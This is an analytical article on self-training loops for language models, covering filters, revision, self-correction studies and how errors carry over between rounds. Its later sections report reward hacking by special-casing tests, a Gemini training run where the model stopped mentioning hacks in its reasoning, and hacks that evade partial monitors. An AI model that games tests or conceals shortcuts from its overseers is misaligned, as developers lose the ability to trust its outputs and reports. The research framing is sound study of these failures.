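The consensus gate removes questions that are too easy. The student, the copy being trained, answers each remaining question several times, and the gate drops the question if every answer matches the original answer. As the student improves, more questions become easy enough to drop.

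Gemma 4 E2B scored 37.5% on MMLU before training and 42.7% after OPST without either filter. Pseudo-verification raised this to 45.4%, and adding the consensus gate raised it to 47.7%. Both gains are large compared with the variation between repeated runs, so they are probably real, though Sick and colleagues did not report repeats for the intermediate versions.

Removing wrong answers is unlikely to explain all of the first gain. When Sick and colleagues replaced three quarters of the answers with wrong ones, OPST lost only 1.9 points, less than the 2.7 points that pseudo-verification added. Part of the filter's benefit probably comes from removing badly posed questions.

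Pseudo-verification tests whether an answer is stable, so a wrong answer that the model reproduces each time will pass. The consensus gate should catch the most extreme cases. If the model always gives 24 for the alarm problem, the gate drops the question as already solved. A wrong answer still gets through if the model repeats it after the rewording but it appears in only some of the student's attempts.

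### Weighting examples instead of dropping them

A developer can also keep doubtful examples but give them less weight in training. If example *i* has training loss ℓᵢ (how poorly the model predicts its text) and weight *w*ᵢ, training lowers the average of *w*ᵢℓᵢ. A filter is the special case in which every weight is 1 or 0. The odds rule still applies, with the average weights of right and wrong answers in place of the two accept rates.

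Suppose each answer is weighted by the share of its five verdicts that were favourable. In the voting example, right answers have an average weight of 0.95 and wrong ones 0.40, whether or not the critic's errors are independent. The effective precision is 78%, the same as with one verdict. Weighting by votes therefore doesn't improve precision, as a unanimous cut-off does when errors vary between verdicts, but it avoids discarding right answers.

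Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Weighting Can Help Large Language Models Self-Improve*, compared weighting solutions with dropping them. Llama3-8B wrote 15 answers to each question, and the researchers kept the solutions that reached the majority answer. For each one, they divided the model's average loss on a small set of human-written solutions by its loss on that solution. A ratio near 1 means that the solution is about as predictable to the model as the human-written ones, and a ratio far from 1 means that it is much more or much less predictable.

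Using this number as a weight gave an average accuracy of 34.2% over six tests, about the same as majority voting alone (34.0%). Dropping the most unusual fifth of the solutions gave 40.4%, slightly better than having the model judge its own solutions (38.7%). Among the most unusual solutions with correct answers, Jiang and colleagues found some that repeated themselves, some that skipped essential steps, and some that were right only by coincidence. The method can therefore remove some of the flawed reasoning that a check of final answers would miss.

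This is weaker evidence against weighting than it looks, because the two versions treat some solutions in opposite ways. If the average loss on the human set is 2.0 and a solution's loss is 0.5, the number is 4. The filter may drop this solution as unusual, while the weighted version can count it up to four times as much. Jiang and colleagues attribute weighting's lower average to their crude estimate of the weights. About half of the average difference comes from one school maths test, SVAMP, on which weighting scored 43.3% and dropping scored 62.7%.

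### When a strict filter starves training

Jiang and colleagues got the best results by keeping around 80% of the solutions, and accuracy fell when they kept far fewer. Lee and Liang found a similar pattern. With one answer per question, going from three votes to five reduced the gain from 3.6 to 1.5 points in maths and from 3.8 to 2.6 in science. With eight answers per question, the same change increased both gains. They attribute the smaller gains to the strict filter leaving too few examples when there was only one answer per question.

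A small training set can be useful if it is clean. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained a model to write complete video-game projects and counted how many started without errors. The rate was 8.8% before self-training, 13.6% after the model trained on 67 of its own working projects, and 11.3% after it trained on 8. Each training set also included 111 reference projects. Their strict filter accepted 73 of 888 attempts, or about one in 12.

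The larger danger is losing whole questions. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *a* and the filter keeps a share *t* of right answers, the chance that at least one right answer survives from *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *at*)ⁿ. For a question that the model gets right one time in ten, a 90% chance takes 45 attempts with o3's single check, which kept half of the right answers. It takes 166 attempts with five unanimous checks, which kept 14%, and each attempt needs up to five judging calls. A question that the model gets right nine times in ten needs only 4 and 18 attempts, respectively. A developer who makes the filter stricter without generating more answers will therefore lose the hard questions first.

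## Revising answers instead of discarding them

Revision can save some of the hard questions that a strict filter loses. The model rewrites an answer using the critique, and the loop keeps the new version if it passes the filter. However, the model can also turn right answers into wrong ones.

### Repaired and spoiled answers

Let *a* be the accuracy before revision, *r* the repair rate (the share of wrong answers that become right) and *s* the spoil rate (the share of right answers that become wrong). Accuracy after revision is the right answers left intact plus the wrong ones repaired:

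accuracy after revision = *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

If revision makes 10% of right answers wrong and corrects 25% of wrong ones, a model that starts at 60% accuracy keeps 54 points and gains 10, so it rises to 64%. A model that starts at 90% falls to 83.5%, because it loses 9 points and gains 2.5.

Revision breaks even when the repairs, (1 − *a*)*r*, equal the losses, *as*. Solving for *a* gives the break-even accuracy

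*a*\* = *r* / (*r* + *s*)

which is 0.25/0.35, or 71%, in the example. Below that, revision helps, and above it, revision hurts. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out how steeply the requirement rises. At 75% accuracy the repair rate must be more than 3 times the spoil rate, and at 95% more than 19 times. A model at 95% that spoils more than one right answer in 19 loses accuracy even if it repairs every wrong one.

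Revising again doesn't get around this. If the two rates stay the same, accuracy moves towards the break-even point from either side. It rises from 60% to 64% and then 66.6%, or falls from 90% to 83.5% and then 79.3%. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) reports nearly constant rates over repeated revisions by Llama3-8B.

Two ways of reviewing answers can produce similar final scores even when one spoils more correct answers. In *Curbing Error Propagation in Reasoning Agents via Scoped Arithmetic Feedback* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B started with 124 of 200 school maths problems right. One kind of review repaired five answers and spoiled three, which raised the score to 126. A narrower kind repaired one and spoiled none, which raised it to 125.

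### How SELF revises

In SELF, the model critiques its answer, revises it, and then judges whether to keep the revision. The next model is trained on the question and the revised answer, without the critique, so that it learns to give the better answer straight away.

The one safeguard is that an answer stays as it is if the critique finds no fault. Lu and colleagues argue that the revised answer is therefore at least as good as the original, but this holds only for answers the critic approves. A correct answer that the critic wrongly faults is still sent for revision. When SELF's critic was used as a filter, it rejected about a third of the correct answers.

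That matters less in self-training than it would for a user waiting for a reply, because a filter would have discarded the rejected answers. In the earlier voting example, a single verdict keeps 57 of 60 right answers and 16 of 40 wrong ones, a precision of 78%. The 27 rejects contain 3 right answers and 24 wrong ones. Revising them at the rates above leaves about 9 right and 18 wrong, and a second verdict, if it is as accurate as the first, accepts about 8 right and 7 wrong. The training set grows from 73 examples to 89, but its precision falls to 74%. The revised answers that pass are much less reliable than those accepted the first time, though they may cover questions that would otherwise be missing. They could be even less reliable if the critic favours answers that the model rewrote to meet its objections.

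SELF's evidence for revision dates from 2023 and comes from Vicuna, a weak model. After learning from GPT-4's critiques, Vicuna scored 25.39% on GSM8K, a school maths test, with its first answers and 28.28% after one revision. Revision lowered untrained Vicuna's score from 16.43% to 15.63%, and that of a version trained only on GPT-4's revised answers from 24.49% to 24.44%. After three rounds of self-training, revision still added 1.67 points, bringing the score to 31.31%, compared with 29.87% for majority voting. On SVAMP, another school maths test, the model trained on critiques gained only 0.2 points from revising.

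A model that starts at 25% accuracy can improve even if it revises poorly. Making 10% of its right answers wrong and correcting 7.3% of its wrong ones would produce the whole rise to 28.28%. The same two rates would lower the accuracy of a model that starts at 90% by more than 8 points.

### The dispute over self-correction

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested intrinsic self-correction, in which the model gets no outside feedback. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and used the review to answer again. On 200 GSM8K questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one revision and 89.0% after two. When the experimenters used the true answers to stop the process as soon as an answer was right, accuracy rose to 97.5%. Earlier successes had relied on this kind of help. Huang and colleagues attributed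 the failure to the models' inability to tell reliably whether their reasoning was correct.

Reitich later worked out what GPT-4's scores imply. Its first revision reduced the number of right answers from 191 out of 200 to 183, so it must have spoiled at least eight. When the true answers were used to keep GPT-4 from revising answers that were already right, it corrected exactly four. If it had also corrected four without that safeguard, spoiling more than four of the 191 right answers would have lowered its score.

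Huang and colleagues also objected to unfair comparisons. Revision takes extra computation that could instead be used to generate more answers and take a majority vote. With nine responses per question, a debate between copies of GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote scored 88.2%. In other cases, the revision prompt supplied instructions that a poor first prompt had left out. On a writing task where revision had seemed to help a great deal, a better first prompt scored 81.8, and revising then lowered the score to 75.1.

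The best-known response was to train the model to revise. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) started with Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose accuracy on MATH fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when it revised its answers. They trained it with a two-stage method called SCoRe.

1. Reward correct second attempts, while holding the first attempts close to those of the original model.
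2. Reward both attempts, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse.

Without the first stage, the model tends to write the best first answer it can and then leave it unchanged. After both stages, it scored 60.0% on its first attempt and 64.4% on its second. Revision improved mostly because the model changed fewer correct answers to wrong ones. Before training, it did this on 15.8% of all problems and corrected wrong answers on 4.6%. After training, those rates were 1.4% and 5.8%.

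SCoRe also did well when the total number of solutions, counting revisions, was held fixed. With 32 solutions per problem, majority voting alone added 7.4 points, while writing 16 solutions, revising each once and then voting added 10.5.

This success still depended on outside information, because the rewards in training came from an answer key. Kumar and colleagues' results also cast some doubt on SELF's way of teaching revision. When they fine-tuned the model on corrections built from its own answers, revising raised its score by at most 1.8 points. The model learned either to change almost nothing or to fix the mistakes it made before fine-tuning, which differed from the ones it made afterward.

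### Tests on newer models

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 open models, including some trained for long reasoning. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ (yes/no questions about a text), 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. So revision no longer reliably lowers accuracy on maths, though it still usually does on yes/no questions.

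Some large gains may have little to do with better reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, but it normally scores far above 17.4% on school maths, so something probably went wrong with its first answers. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) warns that for small and medium models, fixing the format of an answer can look like self-correction.

The most favourable results come from *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), in which five recent models revised solutions to satisfiability problems. These problems ask for true/false values that make a logical formula true. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. All five models improved, with Claude Haiku 4.5 rising from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. On Humanity's Last Exam, where checking an answer takes expert knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only 1.2 points, which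 could be luck.

The repair and spoil rates show why the results differ so much. The table lists both rates, calculated from the published counts, and the accuracy at which revision would repair as many answers as it spoils. All figures are percentages.

| Model and test | Before | After | Wrong repaired | Right spoiled | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, MATH | 52.6 | 41.4 | 10 | 30 | 24 |
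| The same after SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 15 | 2 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5 | 86.1 | 48 | 4 | 92 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5 | 92.2 | 27 | 3 | 91 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, satisfiability | 78.6 | 92.7 | 68 | 1 | 99 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, Humanity's Last Exam | 13.5 | 20.0 | 17 | 63 | 22 |

The two reasoning models on GSM8K have almost the same break-even point. One started well below it and gained 6.5 points, while the other started just above it and lost a little. A cap on reasoning length cut off about half of Phi's first solutions, so some of its repairs may come from the extra reasoning it could do when revising. In the last row, accuracy rose by nearly half even though the model changed almost two thirds of its right answers to wrong ones. A model that starts at 13.5% on a multiple-choice test could gain as much by picking new options nearly at random.

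*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) compared revising an answer with answering again, which Stav and colleagues did not do. Tao and colleagues ran each of five models ten times with each method. On a multiple-choice maths test, revising was no better than a fresh attempt for four models and slightly worse for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They report no significant gain from revision anywhere, but their figures contain one, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on questions about the order of events (53.0% to 54.8%). Revision did not help newer models on the maths test either. GPT-5.2 went from 84.2% to 83.1% after revising, and GPT-5-mini from 96.8% to 96.4%.

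On this test the models revised their wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as their right ones, which counts against Huang and colleagues' explanation that poor judgement was to blame. The models struggled instead to find a better answer. When Tao and colleagues told them which answers were wrong, they corrected between 16.8% (Llama-3.1-405B) and 41.3% (DeepSeek-R1) of them. Guessing among the three remaining options would correct 33.3%. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) suggests that strong models can be expected to have this difficulty because they no longer make shallow mistakes, and the deeper ones that remain are hard to correct.

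Telling a model to revise more boldly doesn't solve the problem. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) found that prompts that make a model better at fixing wrong answers also make it worse at keeping right ones. In Zhang's comparison of five instructions on BoolQ, the neutral one did the least damage, while the more forceful ones led to more extra errors than extra corrections.

Language models can therefore correct their own reasoning when answers are easy to check, and the blanket claim that they cannot is out of date. Training against an answer key can also teach them to revise while spoiling few correct answers. Without easy checks or such training, revision by a strong model is mostly another attempt at the question. Revision is therefore worth using in a self-training loop only if it works better than a fresh attempt judged by the same critic. It is also safer to revise only the answers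 the critic rejects.

### Correction with outside knowledge

A theorem about self-training seems to promise much more. Gillman, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*, study a model that trains in every round on the original real data plus its own corrected outputs. They measure how far its parameters are from those of the best model of its kind. Under certain conditions, with high probability,

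distance after *t* rounds ≤ τ(1 + *q* + … + *q*ᵗ) + *q*ᵗ × starting distance, where *q* = ρ/(1 + γ)

Here τ is the error from imperfect training and limited real data, ρ grows with the proportion of synthetic data, and γ is the strength of the correction. If ρ is 0.6, then after five rounds without correction (γ = 0) at most 7.8% of the starting distance remains. With γ = 1, *q* halves to 0.3 and at most 0.24% remains. The τ term never disappears. The theorem assumes that the model starts close to the best one and that the share of synthetic data is not too large, though very strong correction roughly doubles the permitted share.

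The theorem depends on an ideal corrector, which replaces the model's outputs with a mixture of one part from the model and γ parts from the best model. With γ = 1, half the corrected data effectively come from the best model, the target of training. A language model revising its own answers can't draw on that model, and if it spoils more answers than it fixes, it makes the data worse.

The experiments used a corrector with knowledge from outside the model. The model generated human movements from written descriptions, and some were physically impossible, such as a foot going through the floor. A program controlling a simulated body then imitated each movement in a physics simulator, which forced the result to obey the laws of physics. With 64 real movements and 64 synthetic ones per round, the model trained on uncorrected movements collapsed over 50 rounds. Its movements became less realistic,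 and their variety drifted away from that of real ones. The model trained on corrected movements stayed stable and was competitive with one trained only on real data.

So an imperfect corrector can be enough if it supplies information the model lacks. The laws of physics can't determine whether a movement fits its description, but enforcing them removes a kind of error that the model kept making. Gillman and colleagues left language models to future work. For language models, the closest equivalents to the physics-based corrector are probably tools such as unit tests and calculators, not the model's own critique.

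### Revising for conduct

The best-known use of critique and revision has no answer key. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic wanted a model to stop giving harmful replies without paying people to label harmful ones. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts that people had written to provoke bad behaviour.

One prompt was a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The researchers then asked the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its reply, and it wrote that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might break the law. When they asked it to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, it advised against getting into the neighbour's wifi. They repeated these two steps several times, each time drawing a principle at random from a short written list, the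 "constitution". Finally, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised replies, without the critiques.

Bai and colleagues found that harmfulness fell with repeated revisions, and that writing a critique first gave less harmful replies than revising directly. Crowdworkers also compared the trained models in open conversation, choosing the more helpful or the less harmful reply, and preferred the final model to earlier ones trained on human labels of harm. But after the revision stage, that model was also trained with reinforcement learning on a model's judgements of which reply was better, so the preference is not evidence for revision alone.

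Revision was easier here than in maths. The first model gave harmful replies because it had learned to be helpful whatever the request, and it could often recognise them once it was given a principle describing what to look for. Huang and colleagues would object that the revision prompt contains instructions missing from the first prompt, which would make this an unfair test of self-correction. But the purpose here is to make training data, and the added instructions let the new model learn to follow the principles without having them in its prompt. The outside information comes from the people who wrote the principles.

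## Errors that the model's own judgement misses

If a loop has no outside information, the critic's approval alone determines what the model learns next. Lee and Liang got large gains from such a loop, but they warn that it can reinforce systematic mistakes, overfit to the verifier's preferences and make a model more confident in flawed reasoning. An early forum post, *Model-driven feedback could amplify alignment failures*, gave a similar warning, though it acknowledged that experiments until then had found more benefit than harm. As the voting example showed, extra votes don't catch an error that the critic approves every time. Such errors have several causes, and each needs a different check.

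### Mistakes that writer and critic share

Suppose a model always takes half of 12 to be 8. It will answer the alarm problem with 4 + 12 + 8 = 24. When it critiques this answer, it may check every step, but it will make the same mistake in halving 12, get 24 and approve the answer.

A second model can catch this error only if it doesn't make the same one. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how far two models' mistakes overlap with a score called CAPA:

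CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models agree when they give the same answer, right or wrong. Chance agreement is how often they would agree if their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. CAPA is 0 when the models agree only at the chance rate and 1 when they always agree. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

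The table below applies the simple version to a filter. Two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. One model writes the answers, and the filter keeps each answer that the second model also gives. In the middle column, the two models have 12 wrongly answered questions in common, and they choose the same wrong option on 8 of them.

| | Independent errors | Partly shared | Identical models |
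|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 72 | 80 |
| Same wrong answer | 1.3 | 8 | 20 |
| Precision | 98% | 90% | 80% |
| CAPA | 0 | 0.42 | 1 |

Goel and colleagues tested whether judge models mark more leniently when the model they are judging resembles them. They gave 39 models 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard exam in 14 subjects. Each model answered the questions once by multiple choice and once in its own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Nine judge models then marked the free answers right or wrong without an answer key.

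Every judge gave higher marks to models more like itself, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Accuracy explains part of this, since accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still 0.60 to 0.65 for judges of up to 27 billion parameters and 0.35 to 0.45 for larger ones. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and Llama 51%.

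These correlations compare whole models, so they can't show why a judge accepted a particular wrong answer. The judge may have learned the same falsehood, or it may be biased towards a familiar way of writing. Earlier studies that Goel and colleagues cite found that judges are biased towards their own text. The remedy depends on the cause, because rewriting all answers in one neutral style might reduce a bias towards familiar wording but would not correct a shared falsehood.

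Using a different model, even a weaker one, may help. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, in 12 pairs. The strong model gained more on tasks where the two models were less alike. But they also found that leading models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models improved. That was in early 2025, and the errors shared by the whole panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* suggest that the problem persists.

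A calculator is a better check on arithmetic than another language model, because it gives the correct result whatever the first model wrote. Similarly, running a program is a better way to check that it works than asking a critic model. No such tool exists for factual and open-ended questions, so the developer needs a reliable reference text or a person who knows the answer.

### Right answers reached the wrong way

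An answer key would catch the 24, but not a right answer reached through bad steps. Suppose a model answers questions with five options, and either solves a question properly or guesses. If it solves 90% of attempts, lucky guesses add another 2%, so 98% of the solutions that match the key are sound. If it solves only 10%, lucky guesses add 18%, so only 36% of the matching solutions are sound.

Zheng and colleagues' audit found the same trend, with right answers resting on faulty steps more often as the problems got harder. This happened even though models do not simply guess and questions without answer options are harder to get right by luck.

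Generating more answers makes this worse if the filter checks only the final one. Eight random guesses at a five-option question include at least one right answer 83% of the time. So most questions that the model can't solve at all would still supply a training example.

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* showed that tests of final answers may not reveal the damage. But in an experiment on code, the reasoning in approved examples did change the trained model's answers. The experiment was about reward hacking, which means getting credit by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

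*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* gave GPT-4o-mini short programming problems, each with a set of test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program fails that test, so the model can pass it only by adding a special case for that input, which counts as a hack.

1. A system prompt (standing instructions placed before the problem) told the model to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases. It did so 28% of the time.
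2. The experimenters sampled ten solutions to each problem, chose honest ones with the help of a model judge, and removed any remaining hacks. Reading by hand turned up two or three that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples, either with the original system prompt or without it.
4. They measured how often the trained models hacked on new problems of the same kind.

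Training on honest programs with the prompt kept reduced hacking, as one would expect. Training on them without the prompt raised hacking above the untrained model's rate, although the data contained no hacks.

The likely cause is the reasoning that the model wrote before each program. Half of these passages mention the test cases, 32% state an intention to pass them, and 20% point out that one is wrong. In one passage, the task is to return the largest of three numbers. The model writes that the tests seem to expect the first number and that it will return that number in certain cases, but then it writes an ordinary, correct program. Such reasoning is a response to instructions when the system prompt is present, but without the prompt the model learns to produce it unprompted.

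This evidence comes from only one coding task and a multiple-choice variant of it. The experimenters did not try training on the programs without the reasoning, and one commenter guessed that most of the effect would disappear if they did. The experimenters think the effect is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

The result matters most for loops that generate answers under one set of instructions and then train the model without those instructions. This is common and often useful. Constitutional AI used it to make a model follow written principles that were no longer in its prompt. But the same technique can apparently also teach a bad habit, even if a filter has removed every bad outcome.

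*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* describes a method in which a model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains on them as though the prompt had permitted it. This prevented models from learning to write special-case code to pass incorrect tests, overwrite the code that graded them, or flatter users. The paper reports that the method works only with the right contrast between the two prompts, and that the opposite contrast strongly induces misbehaviour.

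Maths solutions can be checked with little work by changing the numbers in the problem and applying the same solution again. Suppose a solution gives half of 12 as 8, and a second error happens to cancel the first. If the alarm first rings 6 times instead of 4, the errors will probably no longer cancel, and the answer will be wrong. On-Policy Self-Training rewords the question but keeps the numbers, so the same errors could cancel again and the flawed solution could pass.

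### Traits that leave no mark in the text

Even a check of every step examines only the text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pick up a trait from text that contains no visible trace of it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the design. The experimenters tell a "teacher" model in a prompt that it is obsessed with cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers alone.

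The numbers contain no references to cats, so a filter for the trait would have nothing to remove. Yet a student model trained on them sometimes names cats as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B. Schrodi and colleagues later found it in Gemma 3 4B.

Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when teacher and student came from different base models. A short calculation suggests why. Let Δ be a small change in weights that turns the student into the teacher, and let J describe how the outputs on number sequences respond to changes in the weights. The two models' outputs then differ by about JΔ. One training step of size η, which reduces the squared difference, moves the student's weights by

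ηJᵀJΔ

This step's product with Δ, η|JΔ|², determines how far it moves the student in the teacher's direction. The product is never negative, so copying the teacher's numbers generally moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it. The weights that produce the numbers also help to produce answers about animals. The argument fails for a network with different weights, because the same Δ would have a different effect there.

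The calculation covers one small step and treats the cat prompt as if it were a change in weights, so it makes the effect plausible but does not predict its size. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* traces the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. If that holds generally, the effect is less of a risk for loops that train all the weights. The paper studies open models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether LoRA also explains the GPT results.

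In self-training the writer and the student share a base model by definition, but this doesn't mean that every quirk of the model grows. If they have the same weights and the same prompt, Δ is zero and there is nothing to pass on. Put more exactly, suppose a model trains on a random, unfiltered sample of its own answers. At the start of training the average push on its weights is zero, because making some answers likelier makes others less likely by the same total amount. A filter gives the push a direction:

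average push = Cov(*k*, ∇ log P(*r* | *p*)) / yield

Here *k* is 1 if the filter keeps the answer and 0 if it drops it, and Cov is the covariance. The term ∇ log P(*r* | *p*) is the change in weights that makes answer *r* to question *p* more likely. Training therefore moves the model towards whatever is more common in the kept answers than in the dropped ones. This may be correctness, but it may also be a confident tone or some preference of the critic that no reader would notice.

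The risk of hidden transfer should be greatest when the model that writes the data differs from the model being trained. They differ when the writer is given a special prompt that the developer removes before training. They also differ when the latest model writes the data but each round of training restarts from the original model, as in STaR. A trait that the latest model has picked up could then pass to the fresh copy through answers that look clean. The calculation implies this, but no experiment here has shown it.

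Reading the data cannot rule this out, so the developer has to test how the trained model behaves on unrelated questions. Training a model from another family on the same data helps find the cause, because a purely subliminal trait should not transfer. The reward-hacking experimenters made a similar comparison by training three other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest programs. In every model, removing the system prompt led to more hacking than keeping it, so the readable reasoning must cause at least part of the effect. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself, so part of it may be subliminal.

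The effect also depended on how often the model hacked before training. Training without the prompt made GPT-4o hack more, but it made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hack less.

### Shortcuts that the model stops mentioning

Selection can also change what the model writes about its own work. A critic often relies on a solution's explanation and can easily reject the solution if the explanation mentions a shortcut. Training against such explanations may then teach the model to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them.

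*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident of this kind at Google. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts mistakenly affected the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

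If the number of hacks grew in line with those features, there were 126 hacks by the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. The number it did mention fell from 89 to 80, so anyone counting only those would have thought the model was hacking less.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The size of the run and the choice of model limit how far the figures apply elsewhere. Google describes it as a small run that was not part of any production model. Cheng also notes that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, so other models might change less.

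This pressure came from a penalty during training, but a data filter can create a similar one. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 solutions take a shortcut and that 22 of those do not mention it. A filter that drops every admitted shortcut removes 178 solutions and keeps 822. Precision rises from 80% to 97%, but none of the 22 remaining shortcuts is mentioned, so the model gets no examples of admitting to one.

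*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) tested what happens when a monitor can detect only some reward hacks. It trained SmolLM2, a very small model with 135 million parameters, in six environments. In one, a flaw in the reward raised the score for words such as "indeed" and "actually", and without intervention the model used both often. Filtering out or penalising the detected hacks nearly eliminated the detectable forms, but the model still hacked at a high rate, almost entirely in ways the monitor couldn't detect.

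The paper's own method, GRAFT, uses detected hacks instead of discarding them. It confines what the model learns from them to one part of the network and later removes that part. Until then, the model hacks but doesn't learn to avoid the monitor. The method reduced hacking while keeping the improvement on the intended tasks.

Filtering worked much better in *Countdown-Code* (2026), where the filter could find all the hacks. The study fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on worked examples and then trained it with reinforcement learning. Ordinary filtering left some hacks in the examples. When the experimenters removed all of them before fine-tuning, hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model's true reward settled at about 0.78. Penalising detected hacks during reinforcement learning also preserved honest performance.

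Filtering and penalties hid the hacking in one study and largely stopped it in the other. The models and tasks differ, but the most likely reason for the different results is how much information the detector had. In *Countdown-Code*, it had access to the true reward or to which attempts were hacks. A model judging its own work has neither, and it is least likely to detect a shortcut when the solution doesn't mention it. For code, hidden tests can expose such a shortcut because they check what the program does without relying on the explanation.

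### What a small set of human labels can add

*Model-driven feedback could amplify alignment failures* recommends relying mainly on people for feedback, while acknowledging that this is slower and sometimes less accurate. It also describes a compromise in which the model writes critiques but a person makes the final judgement.

People can't read every example in a large self-training loop, but they can check a random sample to estimate how high the error rate could be. If someone checks *n* randomly chosen examples and finds no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 300 examples, that limit is about 1%. If an error affects 2% of the data, checking 20 examples gives only a 33% chance of seeing it at least once, while checking 100 gives an 87% chance. The sample should come from the examples the filter kept, since these contain the errors the critic approved.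 It should also include enough hard questions, where right answers most often rest on faulty steps.

What human checkers look for matters as much as how many examples they read. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* prints ten random examples from its hand-checked data. In one that is rated innocent, the task is to count the swaps of neighbours needed to sort a list of zeros and ones. The reasoning gives the correct method, which is to count the zeros to the right of each 1, but the program counts those to the left. For the list 0, 1, which is already sorted, it returns one swap instead of none. The example stayed in the data because the check was for special cases, and the program contains none.

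## Running several rounds: how errors carry over and when to stop

When a wrong answer passes the filter, the model learns it and may write it again in the next round, where much the same critic judges it. Small differences in how often the critic accepts each kind of answer can therefore add up over several rounds.

### Errors that the critic never catches

Suppose that 60% of a model's answers are right, 30% contain errors that the critic usually detects, and 10% contain errors that it never detects ("unseen errors"). The filter keeps 90% of the right answers, 20% of those with detectable errors and all of those with unseen errors. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 54 right ones, 6 with detectable errors and 10 with unseen errors, so 77% of the 70 kept answers are right. If training makes the model reproduce this mix exactly, it starts the next round with 77% of its answers right.

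| Rounds completed | Right | Detectable errors | Unseen errors | Share of these answers the filter accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 70% |
| 1 | 77% | 9% | 14% | 85% |
| 2 | 81% | 2% | 17% | 90% |
| 3 | 81% | 0.4% | 19% | 92% |
| 4 | 80% | 0.1% | 20% | 92% |

Accuracy rises by 21 points in two rounds because the filter removes nearly all the detectable errors. After that, it removes mostly right answers, dropping a tenth of them each round and none of the errors it can't detect. The ratio of right answers to undetectable errors therefore starts at 6 to 1, falls by a tenth each round, and would be even after 17 rounds. The critic's approval rate keeps rising slowly throughout, so a developer who tracked only that rate would think the model was still improving.

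The calculation assumes that training copies the kept mix perfectly, even on new questions, and that the filter's rates stay the same even though the critic is also being trained. It also assumes that right answers and unseen errors compete on the same questions. If all the unseen errors instead fall on a tenth of the questions, which the model always gets wrong, and every question keeps equal weight in the data, accuracy goes from 60% to 81%, 88% and 90%. The unseen errors stay at 10% because there are no right answers to those questions for them to displace. Errors that the model makes every time therefore limit its accuracy, but an error that it makes only sometimes can spread if it always passes the filter.

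### What the theory predicts

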